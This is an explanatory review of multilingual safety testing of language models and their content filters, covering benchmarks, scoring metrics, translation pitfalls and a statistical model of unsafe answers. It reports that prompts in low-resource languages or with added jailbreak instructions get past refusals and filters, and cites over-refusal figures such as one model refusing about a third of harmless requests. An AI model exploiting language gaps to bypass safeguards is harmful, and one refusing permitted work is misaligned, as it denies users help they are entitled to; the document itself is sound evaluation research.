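# Safety Evaluation of Language Models and Their Content Filters Across Languages

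## What is tested and how results are scored

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to write replies to what users type. Some users ask for help with dangerous things, such as committing fraud or hurting someone, so developers add safeguards. Researchers, companies and governments test these safeguards by sending harmful requests and counting how often the system helps.

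Most of this testing happens in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (LLM stands for large language model), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that even widely written languages other than English received minimal attention. Most multilingual benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test requests with a scoring rule, cover between 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. These benchmarks also tend to cover the same languages. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (2026), Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and counted 111 languages, but Chinese appeared 22 times, while Burmese, Nyanja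 and Tagalog appeared once each.

### Refusals and filters

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, in Telugu, for help laundering money. In many products, the message first goes to a content filter, also called a guard model. This is a separate classifier that labels the message safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the system blocks the message before it reaches the language model.

If the filter lets the message through, the language model either helps or declines. Developers train the model to decline harmful requests by giving it example requests with the answers they prefer, and this trained tendency is called its built-in refusal. A filter may then check the reply before the user sees it. In a product with all of these safeguards, the money launderer gets an answer only if the filter misses the question, the model complies, and the filter misses the reply.

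In outline, Microsoft's default safety policies for the OpenAI models it hosts use a filter that rates text as safe, low, medium or high in severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter checks both users' prompts and the model's replies, and blocks text that exceeds a set threshold. Customers can change the settings, so two products built on the same model may block different things.

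What a test measures depends on which part of the system is tested. Testers can send prompts directly to the model to measure its built-in refusals, or run labelled texts through the filter alone to measure its performance. Testing the finished product measures all the parts together, so a good result can hide a weakness in one of them. For example, the model might comply with nearly any request in Telugu while the filter works well in that language, or the reverse. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the product separately, since model and filter failures need different fixes.

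### Why English results may not carry over

In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) explain that models learn many languages in the first stage of training, from large and varied collections of text, but that later safety training uses mostly English examples. A model can therefore understand a Bengali request well enough to answer it without having learned that it should refuse.

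The first stage of training is also uneven across languages. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Chinese made up only 0.13% of the training text of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and blame largely the same causes: uneven training text, too few examples of preferred answers from native speakers, and poor transfer of what the model learned about safety in English.

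*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) provides some evidence on this last point by examining how models represent prompts internally. Within one language, the representations of literal and culturally adapted versions of a prompt are close together, but both connect only weakly to the patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so it is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

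Filters have a similar problem, since they learn from texts that someone has already labeled safe or unsafe. Krasnodębska and colleagues observe that these texts are predominantly English and reflect Western norms. Microsoft specifically trained and tested its text filters for the four categories above in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality "might vary" in other languages, which include Hindi and Arabic.

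Translated training data cannot fully supply cultural knowledge. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of frauds built around *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants hand over a large lump-sum deposit. Translating a generic English list of frauds would never produce one. The paper also cites advice that is harmless in one country but a blunder in another, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you gift in France, where they signify death, or writing name tags in red ink in South Korea.

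Researchers expect the largest gaps in low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By this measure, Vietnamese and Czech are high-resource, Korean and Arabic are medium-resource, and Malay and Bengali are low-resource. The classification has little relation to the number of speakers. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, as Mustafa and Wu point out. Mustafa and Wu also distinguish a shortage of text from a shortage of tests, because a language can have a fair amount of text online and still have no safety benchmark.

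All this gives reason to expect a safety gap between English and other languages, but not in every model. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 combinations of model and settings, and 22 were least safe in English.

### The steps of a test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere, which followed the usual testing sequence for two models in ten languages.

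The testers first chose categories of harm: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). They then defined an acceptable answer for each. In the privacy category, for instance, the answer must not endorse, enable or encourage the disclosure of private information. There is no standard list of categories. Krasnodębska and colleagues found studies with a single category and one with 44, and the same category name often covered different things, so results are hard to combine.

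Prompts can be translated literally, transcreated, or written natively. For example, a literal Telugu translation of a request to find the home address of a woman called Emily in Ohio keeps both the name and the place. Transcreation adapts the prompt to the culture, giving the woman a Telugu name and a home in Vijayawada. A native prompt has no English original. A Telugu speaker might write a request that starts from someone's profile on a matrimonial website.

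Literal translation is cheap and gives testers the same requests in every language, so they can compare results item by item. But the translations can be odd. Vij and colleagues note that leaving an English name in a translated prompt makes it a mixture of languages, which makes the test less effective. Native prompts are closer to what people really write, and they cover harms that nobody would think of in English. However, their results are harder to compare across languages. If the Telugu prompts are harder than the English ones, a higher failure rate in Telugu is weak evidence that the model handles Telugu worse. Mustafa and Wu examined 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and found that 25 of the 37 mix methods and only eight consist entirely of native material.

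The testers then collect answers. These vary by chance, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and help the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected ten answers to each prompt. The government testers took their results from a single run per language, after repeated runs in English and Japanese had looked consistent enough. Small differences deserve some caution in any case. If 80 of 100 answers are acceptable, the standard error is four percentage points, so a language that scores 77% may be no worse than one that scores 80%.

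Of the studies in the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 26 used only automated grading of the answers, 12 combined it with human grading, and four used only human grading. The automated grader is often a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. A model judge may be less accurate in some languages than in others. In the joint exercise, a model judge and human annotators both graded the answers, and the human grade was used when the two disagreed.

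Finally, the testers compare languages. Mustafa and Wu argue for publishing a separate result for each language. An average can hide a low score in one language. If nine languages score 90% and a tenth scores 50%, the average is still 86%.

### Scoring a model's answers

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which some papers call the jailbreak success rate:

Attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ harmful requests

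Papers differ over what counts as an unsafe answer, so their rates of unsafe answers are rarely comparable. Choi and colleagues count answers that give only partial or indirect guidance as unsafe. A stricter definition would produce a lower rate from the same answers.

A low rate can also mislead. A model that replies to a harmful Telugu request with gibberish has not helped anyone, and the attack counts as a failure, but it would be strange to credit the model with good judgement. Choi and colleagues count irrelevant and incoherent replies separately for this reason. The governments' joint exercise built the same concern into its main measure:

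Acceptability rate = answers that are both safe and relevant ÷ all answers graded

Gibberish is also unacceptable by this definition because it is not relevant. A model can give a safe and relevant answer without refusing, for example by explaining why money laundering is illegal and how banks detect it. Vij and colleagues therefore separately report the refusal rate, which is the share of answers in which the model explicitly refuses.

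A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. It would also be useless. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) makes the point that blocking harm at the cost of refusing harmless requests is not full alignment, that is, not yet the behaviour developers want. Testers therefore send harmless requests too, preferably ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer:

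Over-refusal rate = harmless requests declined or blocked ÷ harmless requests

Over-refusal can differ between languages, as unsafe answers can. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models before and after safety training on harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in English and five other languages. A model judge picked the better of each pair of answers, and the downside of safety training was measured by how often the judge preferred the answer from the model without it. This rate was higher than in English for most of the non-English results, and in a substantial share of cases the training also gave less protection than it did in English.

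### Scoring a filter

A filter only sorts messages, so its scores come from counting four outcomes. It can flag a harmful message (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN). It can wrongly flag a harmless message (a false positive, FP) or correctly let it pass (a true negative, TN). From these counts testers calculate:

Recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

False positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

Precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

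F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches. *SEALGuard* (2025) calls it "defense success rate" and reports that, for one commercial filter, it fell from 59.74% in English to 29.4% in Southeast Asian languages. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, so it measures the filter's part in over-refusal. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 to summarise performance, as do many other evaluations of filters.

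A single score can leave out a lot. In a hypothetical test, a filter checks 1,000 messages in English and 1,000 in a second language, and 100 messages in each set are harmful.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Harmful messages caught | 90 | 70 |
| Harmful messages missed | 10 | 30 |
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 45 | 18 |
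| Precision | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The filter has nearly the same F1 score in both languages, even though it misses three times as many harmful messages in the second language. It also flags fewer harmless messages there, which largely offsets the additional misses in the F1 score. This benefits ordinary users but does not protect people put at risk by the 20 additional harmful messages that the filter misses. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the filter labels correctly, is even more misleading, because it is higher in the second language (95.2%) than in English (94.5%) despite the weaker protection.

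This pattern also appears in real results. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several filters reach high precision by flagging too little text in languages other than English, which inflates their accuracy while their recall drops sharply. A low false positive rate can also mislead, because a filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero. Zhao and colleagues mark the best false positive rates only among filters with a recall of at least 0.5.

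F1 also depends on the share of test messages that are harmful. At the recall and false positive rates in the table, a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages gives an F1 of 0.92 in English and 0.81 in the second language. If only 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, which is probably closer to ordinary traffic, F1 falls to 0.26 in English and 0.38 in the second language. The second language then has the higher F1, although the filter still misses 30 harmful messages in that language and only 10 in English.

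## Tests that translate the same prompts into many languages

Testers translate one English prompt set literally to get matched prompts, the same requests in every language. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of the English prompts and 12% of the Thai ones, testers attribute the ten-point gap to language, because the topics, mix of harms and number of prompts are the same in both. This inference holds only if translation changes nothing else about the prompts.

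### Three translated benchmarks

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts that native speakers translated into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Fifteen of the prompts come from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The other 300 are the first sentences of dialogues from an Anthropic red-teaming collection, in which people deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. A separate group of native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate of over 97%.

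*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduces XSafety, which has 200 prompts in each of 14 categories. That makes 2,800 prompts per language and 28,000 across its ten languages, which are English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. Wang and colleagues wanted prompts that developers had not already used in training, so they avoided the popular English sets from OpenAI and Anthropic. They took thirteen categories from a Chinese benchmark and one from an English benchmark, and removed prompts tied to China. Professional translators proofread drafts from Google Translate twice, changing 15.5% in the first round and 3.4% in the second. The translators could adjust a sentence if the harm did not carry over into the target culture, so the prompts match across languages a little less exactly than MultiJail's.

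M-ALERT is much larger, with about 15,000 prompts per language and 75,000 in total. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) created it by extending an English benchmark called ALERT to French, German, Italian and Spanish. The team translated every prompt with three machine translation systems, used a program to estimate the quality of each translation, and kept the one with the highest score. They discarded 0.2% of the prompts because no translation reached the minimum score. Human reviewers rated a sample of the translations 0.95 out of 1 on average.

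### Results on the models of 2023 and 2024

Developers have since replaced all the models in these early tests, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. However, they led people to expect models to be safest in English. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in the two 2023 studies.

| Model | Benchmark | English | Average of other languages | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
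| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | MultiJail | 0.6 | 10.2 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4 | MultiJail | 1.0 | 6.0 | 12.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | XSafety | 1.0 | 15.9 | 37.4 |
| PaLM 2 | XSafety | 10.3 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| Llama 2 | XSafety | 14.6 | 23.6 | not supported |
| Vicuna | XSafety | 6.0 | 33.4 | 81.6 |

On MultiJail, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 2 of the 315 English prompts and 89 of their Bengali translations. For both ChatGPT and GPT-4, the average rate of unsafe answers was about three times as high in the three low-resource languages as in the three high-resource ones.

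These averages understate the security problem, because an attacker needs only one weak language. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer to 45% of the prompts in at least one language, and GPT-4 did so for 27%. When they added a known English jailbreak instruction, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72% in English and 81% in the other languages, a much smaller relative gap than without the jailbreak.

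Part of the gap on XSafety may reflect poor comprehension. ChatGPT did worst in the commonsense safety category, which consists of multiple-choice questions about physical danger. If a model misreads a Bengali question and picks the wrong option, its answer counts as unsafe, even though the model has not agreed to help with anything harmful. But the gap also appeared when human annotators checked five other categories. They judged 2.3% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, compared with 5.8% to 10.6% in seven other languages.

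The M-ALERT results fit the expectation less well, because English was often not the safest language. Mistral Small gave safe answers to 93.5% of the English prompts and to at least 95.7% in each of the other four languages. The differences were larger within single categories. On propaganda prompts, 55% of Llama 3.1's answers were safe in English and 96.5% in German. Friedrich and colleagues called a model safe if at least 99% of its answers were safe, and none of the ten models they studied in depth reached that level in all five languages.

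Because the prompts match, testers can also check whether a model gets the same verdict on the same request in two languages. QwQ-32B had nearly equal averages in English (97.6% safe) and German (97.1%), yet the verdict differed for about 5% of the prompts. Friedrich and colleagues generated answers with random sampling, so some verdicts would also change between two runs in English. This is a reason to expect agreement below 100%, although they see no obvious one.

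### Welo Data's study of 79 languages

The widest test of this kind came from a company, Welo Data (2025), which announced results for ten models in 79 languages in November 2025. The results were based on 210,000 model-prompt pairs, or about 266 prompts per model in each language.

For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data used commercial machine translation to translate English prompts from existing benchmarks, including MultiJail, into 78 low-resource languages. People reviewed samples of the translations, and an automated grader labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The rate of unsafe answers was up to 25 percentage points higher in the low-resource languages than in English. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families, both African, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Word order made no meaningful difference, and Welo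 Data attributes the pattern to how much text is available in each family.

The share of unsafe answers in the hate and discrimination category was under 10% in English but 40–50% in several low-resource languages.

That figure is based on few prompts. The study has 14 categories of harm, so if the prompts were spread evenly, each language had about 19 on hate. Two badly translated prompts could then move a language's result by ten percentage points. The "several" languages are also the extreme cases out of 78, and extreme results are usually partly due to chance. The prompt set also included "controversial" and "safe" prompts, but Welo Data's public summaries do not give the proportions.

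Those summaries also do not name the ten models, give a rate for any single language or quantify the grader's agreement with human experts, which they describe only as high. The full paper, *Global Security Blind Spots*, is available only on request.

Welo Data also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells multilingual training data and evaluations, and its parent company, Welocalize, sells translation. Welo Data's sales page *Multilingual AI Infrastructure* uses the study to promote these services. The finding points in the same direction as the academic work of 2023, but the size of the gap needs to be confirmed by a study that publishes rates by model and language.

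A follow-up benchmark cannot confirm this, because Welo Data selected its 50 prompts from the same dataset to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages. The set may be useful for ranking models, but it will exaggerate the typical gap.

### Results on newer models

Tests published in 2026 no longer show a single pattern. When Zhang and colleagues reran MultiJail on models from five developers, OpenAI's GPT models still often did worst in Kiswahili or Javanese, but xAI's Grok models did worst in English, with an unsafe rate of 22.0% compared with 12.3% in Bengali.

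Zhang and colleagues checked whether a failure to understand the prompts could explain Grok's results in Bengali, and saw signs of such failure in only 2.2% of its answers. They also read 300 prompt-answer pairs from models that were least safe in English, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in low-resource languages.

Of the 61 combinations of model and settings in this study, 22 were least safe in English, but these cover only three model families. Sixteen are Grok models under different settings, four are DeepSeek models and two are Claude models. The best evidence that the reversal extends to other models comes from a rerun of part of XSafety, where eight GPT combinations also did worst in English.

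*How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) covers more languages and newer open models. Language models generate its dataset, MSafeTemp, by extending 200 English requests to 60 languages. One model first replaces the harmful words with labelled blanks, because models often refuse to translate an openly harmful request. It then translates the remaining text and fills the blanks in the target language. The table gives percentages for six of the models tested.

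| Model | Unsafe answers, original English | Unsafe answers, translated | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |

An English-only test would rank Olmo among the safest of these models and Llama last. After translation, Olmo has the highest unsafe rate, and Llama does better than both Olmo and Apertus. Qwen's low unsafe rate in English carries over to dozens of languages without many refusals.

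The English column uses the original requests unchanged, while the translated prompts also have new words in the blanks and, in many cases, a paraphrase of the surrounding text. Some of Llama's apparent improvement outside English may therefore come from this rewriting rather than from the change of language. The English column also has only 200 prompts, so the difference between Gemma's 6.5% and 4.2% could easily be due to chance.

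Small models can still show very large gaps in refusal rates between English and low-resource languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 prompts in English and 100 in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both refused all the English prompts, but Llama refused only 7% of the Somali ones and Gemma 60%. The gap in harmful help could be smaller than the gap in refusal rates, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be useless.

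Translating the whole prompt also can't show which part of it causes a change. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split each request into two parts and translated only one into Chinese or Spanish, then swapped which part they translated. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four swaps changed the refusal rate by about five percentage points, and the fourth barely changed it. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

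None of these tests covers the leading closed models of late 2026, and their results differ too much between developers to be a good guide to those models.

### Refusals of harmless requests

The last column of the MSafeTemp table measures over-refusal. Each harmless request uses the same template as a harmful one, with innocent words in the blanks. GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave a harmful answer in any language, but it refused about a third of the harmless requests, and 45% of those in a second set of prompts. The true over-refusal rates are probably lower, because human experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

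There is less evidence on how over-refusal differs between languages, and it is less consistent. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, described in the previous section, found that safety training usually had a larger downside outside English. *TukaBench* (2026) compared harmless prompts in English and six African languages. Models often refused close to half of them. The clearest difference between languages was that off-target or incoherent answers, a separate category from refusals, were more common in the African languages. An Igbo speaker may therefore fail to get help for a different reason than an English speaker, and a test that counts only refusals would not detect this.

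By contrast, *PowerBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which one of two models refused some neutral prompts in English but none in Kiswahili. The effect of language can also depend on the topic. The same paper cites Pan and Xu (2026), who found that Chinese developers' models declined questions about China's politics more often in Chinese than in English. *PowerBench* uses requests on other subjects in eight languages, and across 22 models the refusal rate in Chinese was about average for those languages.

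Tests that combine harmful and harmless prompts need to translate both sets the same way. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used Claude Opus to translate its harmful prompts into five Indian languages, but took its harmless prompts from a dataset translated with IndicTrans2. If a model treats the two sets differently in Hindi, the use of different translators may be part of the reason.

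### What else changes in translation

Even careful translations contain errors. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers recheck MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations. The speakers rated 40 of 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, or 11% in total. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but severe errors like this turned up among the prompts where models looked unexpectedly unsafe in translation. Mistranslation can therefore create the appearance of a safety gap between languages where none exists.

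On average, though, translation quality seems to have a small effect. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate outside English rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%. In their statistical reanalysis, Zhang and colleagues also attribute little of the gap to translation quality. Both results cover only MultiJail's languages, so they are weaker evidence about Welo Data's 78 languages, many of which probably have much worse machine translation.

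A subtler problem arises when a fluent translation slightly changes a prompt's meaning. Friedrich and colleagues illustrate inconsistent safety with a prompt asking Llama 3.1 for a "fake news article" about Donald Trump. In English, the model wrote a spoof in which Trump declares himself a great connoisseur of burgers, which counted as unsafe. In German, it refused. The paper describes the translation as accurate, but the German prompt drops the word "news" and asks for a *gefälschten Artikel*, which is closer to "forged article". That sounds more like deception than satire, so the model may have been responding to a different request.

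Literally translated prompts can also test a model's command of the language more than its safety. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* gives the example of an English prompt about the "ongoing secret mission" of something called "Labs". Qwen 2.5 replied to the English prompt by asking which labs the user meant. Its reply to the literal Amharic translation was hard to interpret, and grading such a reply as safe or unsafe reveals little about the model's built-in tendency to refuse harmful requests.

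Some prompts lose their force even when translated correctly. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated MultiJail prompts that produced unusually large gaps. Twelve contained an idea foreign to the target culture or had lost some of their threatening tone. Examples include references to the FBI, US Social Security numbers and American racial slurs. XSafety largely avoids this problem by leaving out prompts tied to China, but as a result it tests only harms that make sense everywhere.

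English may also have an unfair advantage when it is the original language, because its prompts have natural wording and every other version is a translation. Developers may also have trained their models on the published English text. XSafety reverses the direction of translation for 13 of its 14 categories, where the Chinese prompts are the originals and the English ones are translations. All four models still gave fewer unsafe answers in English. ChatGPT's unsafe rate, for instance, was 1.0% in English and 8.1% in Chinese. Awkward translation therefore cannot explain all of the English advantage in the models of 2023.

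Finally, most matched tests use a single wording of each request, although small changes in wording can affect a model's answer. MSafeTemp has up to 15 variants of each request per language. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that testing only one set of words in the blanks would miss roughly half of the templates that can produce an unsafe answer. The paper also compares generic words with the names of local groups, institutions and events in otherwise identical requests. The two versions led to unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that failed in at least one version failed in both. A translated benchmark can therefore give roughly the right failure rate and still miss many of the requests that a model gets wrong.

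## Statistical separation of the causes of unsafe answers

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of a benchmark's prompts in English and 8% in Thai. Its developer may have given it less safety training in Thai. A few prompts may have changed meaning in translation, or the judge may misclassify Thai answers. The gap may also be due to chance. The attack success rate would be the same in every case, but each cause would need a different remedy.

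*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, possibly a poor one, of an underlying probability. In one example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The same could happen when comparing two languages.

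Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University tried to separate several of these causes using MultiJail. They tested 16 models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each at two to four settings that control how random its answers are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting 1.9 million or so answers.

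### A method from school testing

If two pupils sit different exams and both score 70%, the one who had the harder questions probably knows more. Item response theory accounts for this difference in difficulty by estimating the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The OECD uses it to score PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Each PISA question has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger pupils from weaker ones.

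PISA also has to work in many languages. Sometimes a question is unusually hard for pupils in one country and language group compared with equally able pupils elsewhere. The OECD then gives the question separate values for that group and no longer uses the group's answers to it in the international comparison. Zhang and colleagues look for the same irregularities but treat them as findings rather than as a problem.

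In the safety version, models take the place of pupils and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when x is zero and approaches 1 as x grows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general | Model |
| δ | How much safer (or less safe, if negative) the model is in this language | Model and language |
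| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | Extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

Zhang and colleagues set δ, γ and τ to zero in English, so English is the baseline for every other language.

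In an invented example with α = 1, θ = 0.9, δ = 0 and β = −2, the expression in square brackets is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 for English, and σ(2.9) is 0.95, so the model answers safely 95% of the time. In a language with γ = 0.3, an ordinary prompt (τ = 0) gives σ(2.6) = 0.93. A prompt with τ = 1.2 in the same language gives σ(1.4) = 0.80, so the chance of an unsafe answer rises from 7% to 20%.

If one prompt in ten in a language has τ = 1.2 and the rest are ordinary, the attack success rate is about 8%. A language with γ = 0.5 and no unusual prompts has about the same rate. Testers should start by checking a few prompts and their translations in the first language, while the second probably needs more safety training for all types of prompts.

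The real estimates of α average 2.7, which makes most answers more predictable than in the example. The estimates of γ seem to be negative, since the paper counts a prompt as harder than in English only if its τ is larger than the absolute value of γ. A negative γ makes safe answers more likely.

### Separating the language from the prompt

The data alone cannot show how much of a gap comes from γ and how much from τ. If every prompt is slightly harder in Thai, either a higher γ or a slightly higher τ for every prompt can explain this.

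Zhang and colleagues therefore needed anchors, which are prompts whose difficulty relative to other prompts stays about the same in every language. They excluded prompts that almost all or almost no configurations answered safely. They then picked the 40 remaining prompts that behaved most alike in English and the other languages, and held τ very close to zero for these. The anchors then show how far the language as a whole has shifted.

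For the other 275 prompts, the analysis uses a horseshoe prior, which assumes that most τ values are near zero and a few may be large. The prior shrinks small values towards zero, but a prompt can still get a large τ if the evidence is strong.

The method's weak point is its choice of anchors. Zhang and colleagues tested this choice on simulated data in which they knew the true τ values. With a realistic mixture of harder and easier prompts, 9% of the chosen anchors were wrong when a quarter of prompts had a gap, and 27% were wrong when half did. In the worst case, where half the prompts became harder and none became easier, 60% were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. If translation makes much of a benchmark harder in the same way, the method may incorrectly count this as an effect of the language.

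The formula may also be wrong to give each prompt the same α in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted similar formulas to about 100 models' answers to translated maths and knowledge questions. They measured how closely the rankings of questions matched across languages, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For maths questions, agreement was 0.53 on difficulty but only 0.19 on discrimination. If safety prompts behave the same way, some of what looks like τ may be a change in α. However, the paper traced the instability to particular questions rather than whole languages, which is a good reason to include a term like τ.

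The formula predicts results that Zhang and colleagues held back. Given one safe and one unsafe result, it assigned the safe one a higher probability of being safe about 94% of the time, compared with 89% without τ. For a language left out of the data entirely, the figure was 87.5%, compared with 70% for a prediction from each model's average in the other languages. For a developer left out entirely, it was 83%, slightly below the 86% for a simple table of average results for each prompt and language.

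### Repeated answers

One answer per prompt is a noisy measurement. Zhang and colleagues simulated models whose safety depended on a single underlying trait. That trait accounted for 24% of the variation in results with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten, and more than 85% with 30. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports that a single run puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class, and that ten or more runs give 98% reliability.

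In the Stanford data, answers varied most between runs in low-resource languages. Javanese, Bengali and Kiswahili had the most prompts with both safe and unsafe answers, and English had the fewest. The testers in the governments' joint exercise checked for this variation only in English and Japanese before choosing to do one run per language, which is weak evidence that one run is enough in Kiswahili or Telugu.

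Testers also need to decide how to combine repeated answers. In the invented example, the model gives an unsafe answer to the English prompt about 5% of the time. Averaged over ten answers, the rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten is about 40%. The average describes what an ordinary user can expect, while the chance of at least one unsafe answer is closer to the risk from someone who keeps trying. Chouldechova and colleagues found published comparisons of one kind of rate with the other, which make the method with more attempts look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues count every answer separately, so their rates are averages.

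### Models that are less safe in English

The 22 configurations that did worst in English include every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Four Grok models and one DeepSeek model account for 20 of the 22, so these cases are far from independent. Counting only one configuration per model, six of 16 models did worst in English. The choice of English as the baseline makes little difference. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other nine languages as the baseline, 19 to 22 configurations still did worst in English.

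The gap varies widely between models. Grok models that answer immediately gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali ones. For Grok models that first reason step by step, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. The DeepSeek configurations gave unsafe answers to only about 3% of prompts across all languages, so their reversal matters much less in practice.

Poor comprehension explains little of Grok's gap between languages. Answers showing signs of it were most common in Javanese. Excluding those answers and blocked requests raised the Javanese unsafe rate from 15.4% to 16.1%, still below the corresponding English rate of 22.3%.

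Zhang and colleagues then ran 53 of the configurations on about 300 XSafety prompts in each of ten languages. Again, 22 did worst in English, but this group no longer included eight Grok configurations and now included the eight GPT ones. This is fairly good evidence that the reversal is not specific to MultiJail, especially as most of XSafety's English prompts are translations from Chinese. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, because each configuration answered each prompt only once this time.

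Other researchers have found the same reversal in DeepSeek's models. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that these models produced harmful content more readily in English than in Chinese. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese and scored them from 0 (full compliance with harmful requests) to 1 (refusal). DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 over all four languages, and DeepSeek R1 also did slightly better over all four. Grok 4.3 scored 0.72 on both measures. Most other models were equally safe or somewhat less safe outside English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53.

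GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect scores in this test only because filters in their developers' systems blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The scores therefore do not measure how well either model itself refuses such prompts in any language.

Nobody has yet explained the reversal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. In the formula, Grok's results appear as a low θ and mostly positive δ values outside English, but these values only describe the pattern.

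### Gaps in particular prompts

A large τ likewise shows only that a prompt behaves unusually in one language, and a person still has to find out why.

In Javanese, 44% of non-anchor prompts were harder than in English, compared with 34% in Kiswahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. The differences in difficulty from English are mostly specific to individual prompts, because language and category of harm together explain only 8% of the variation in τ.

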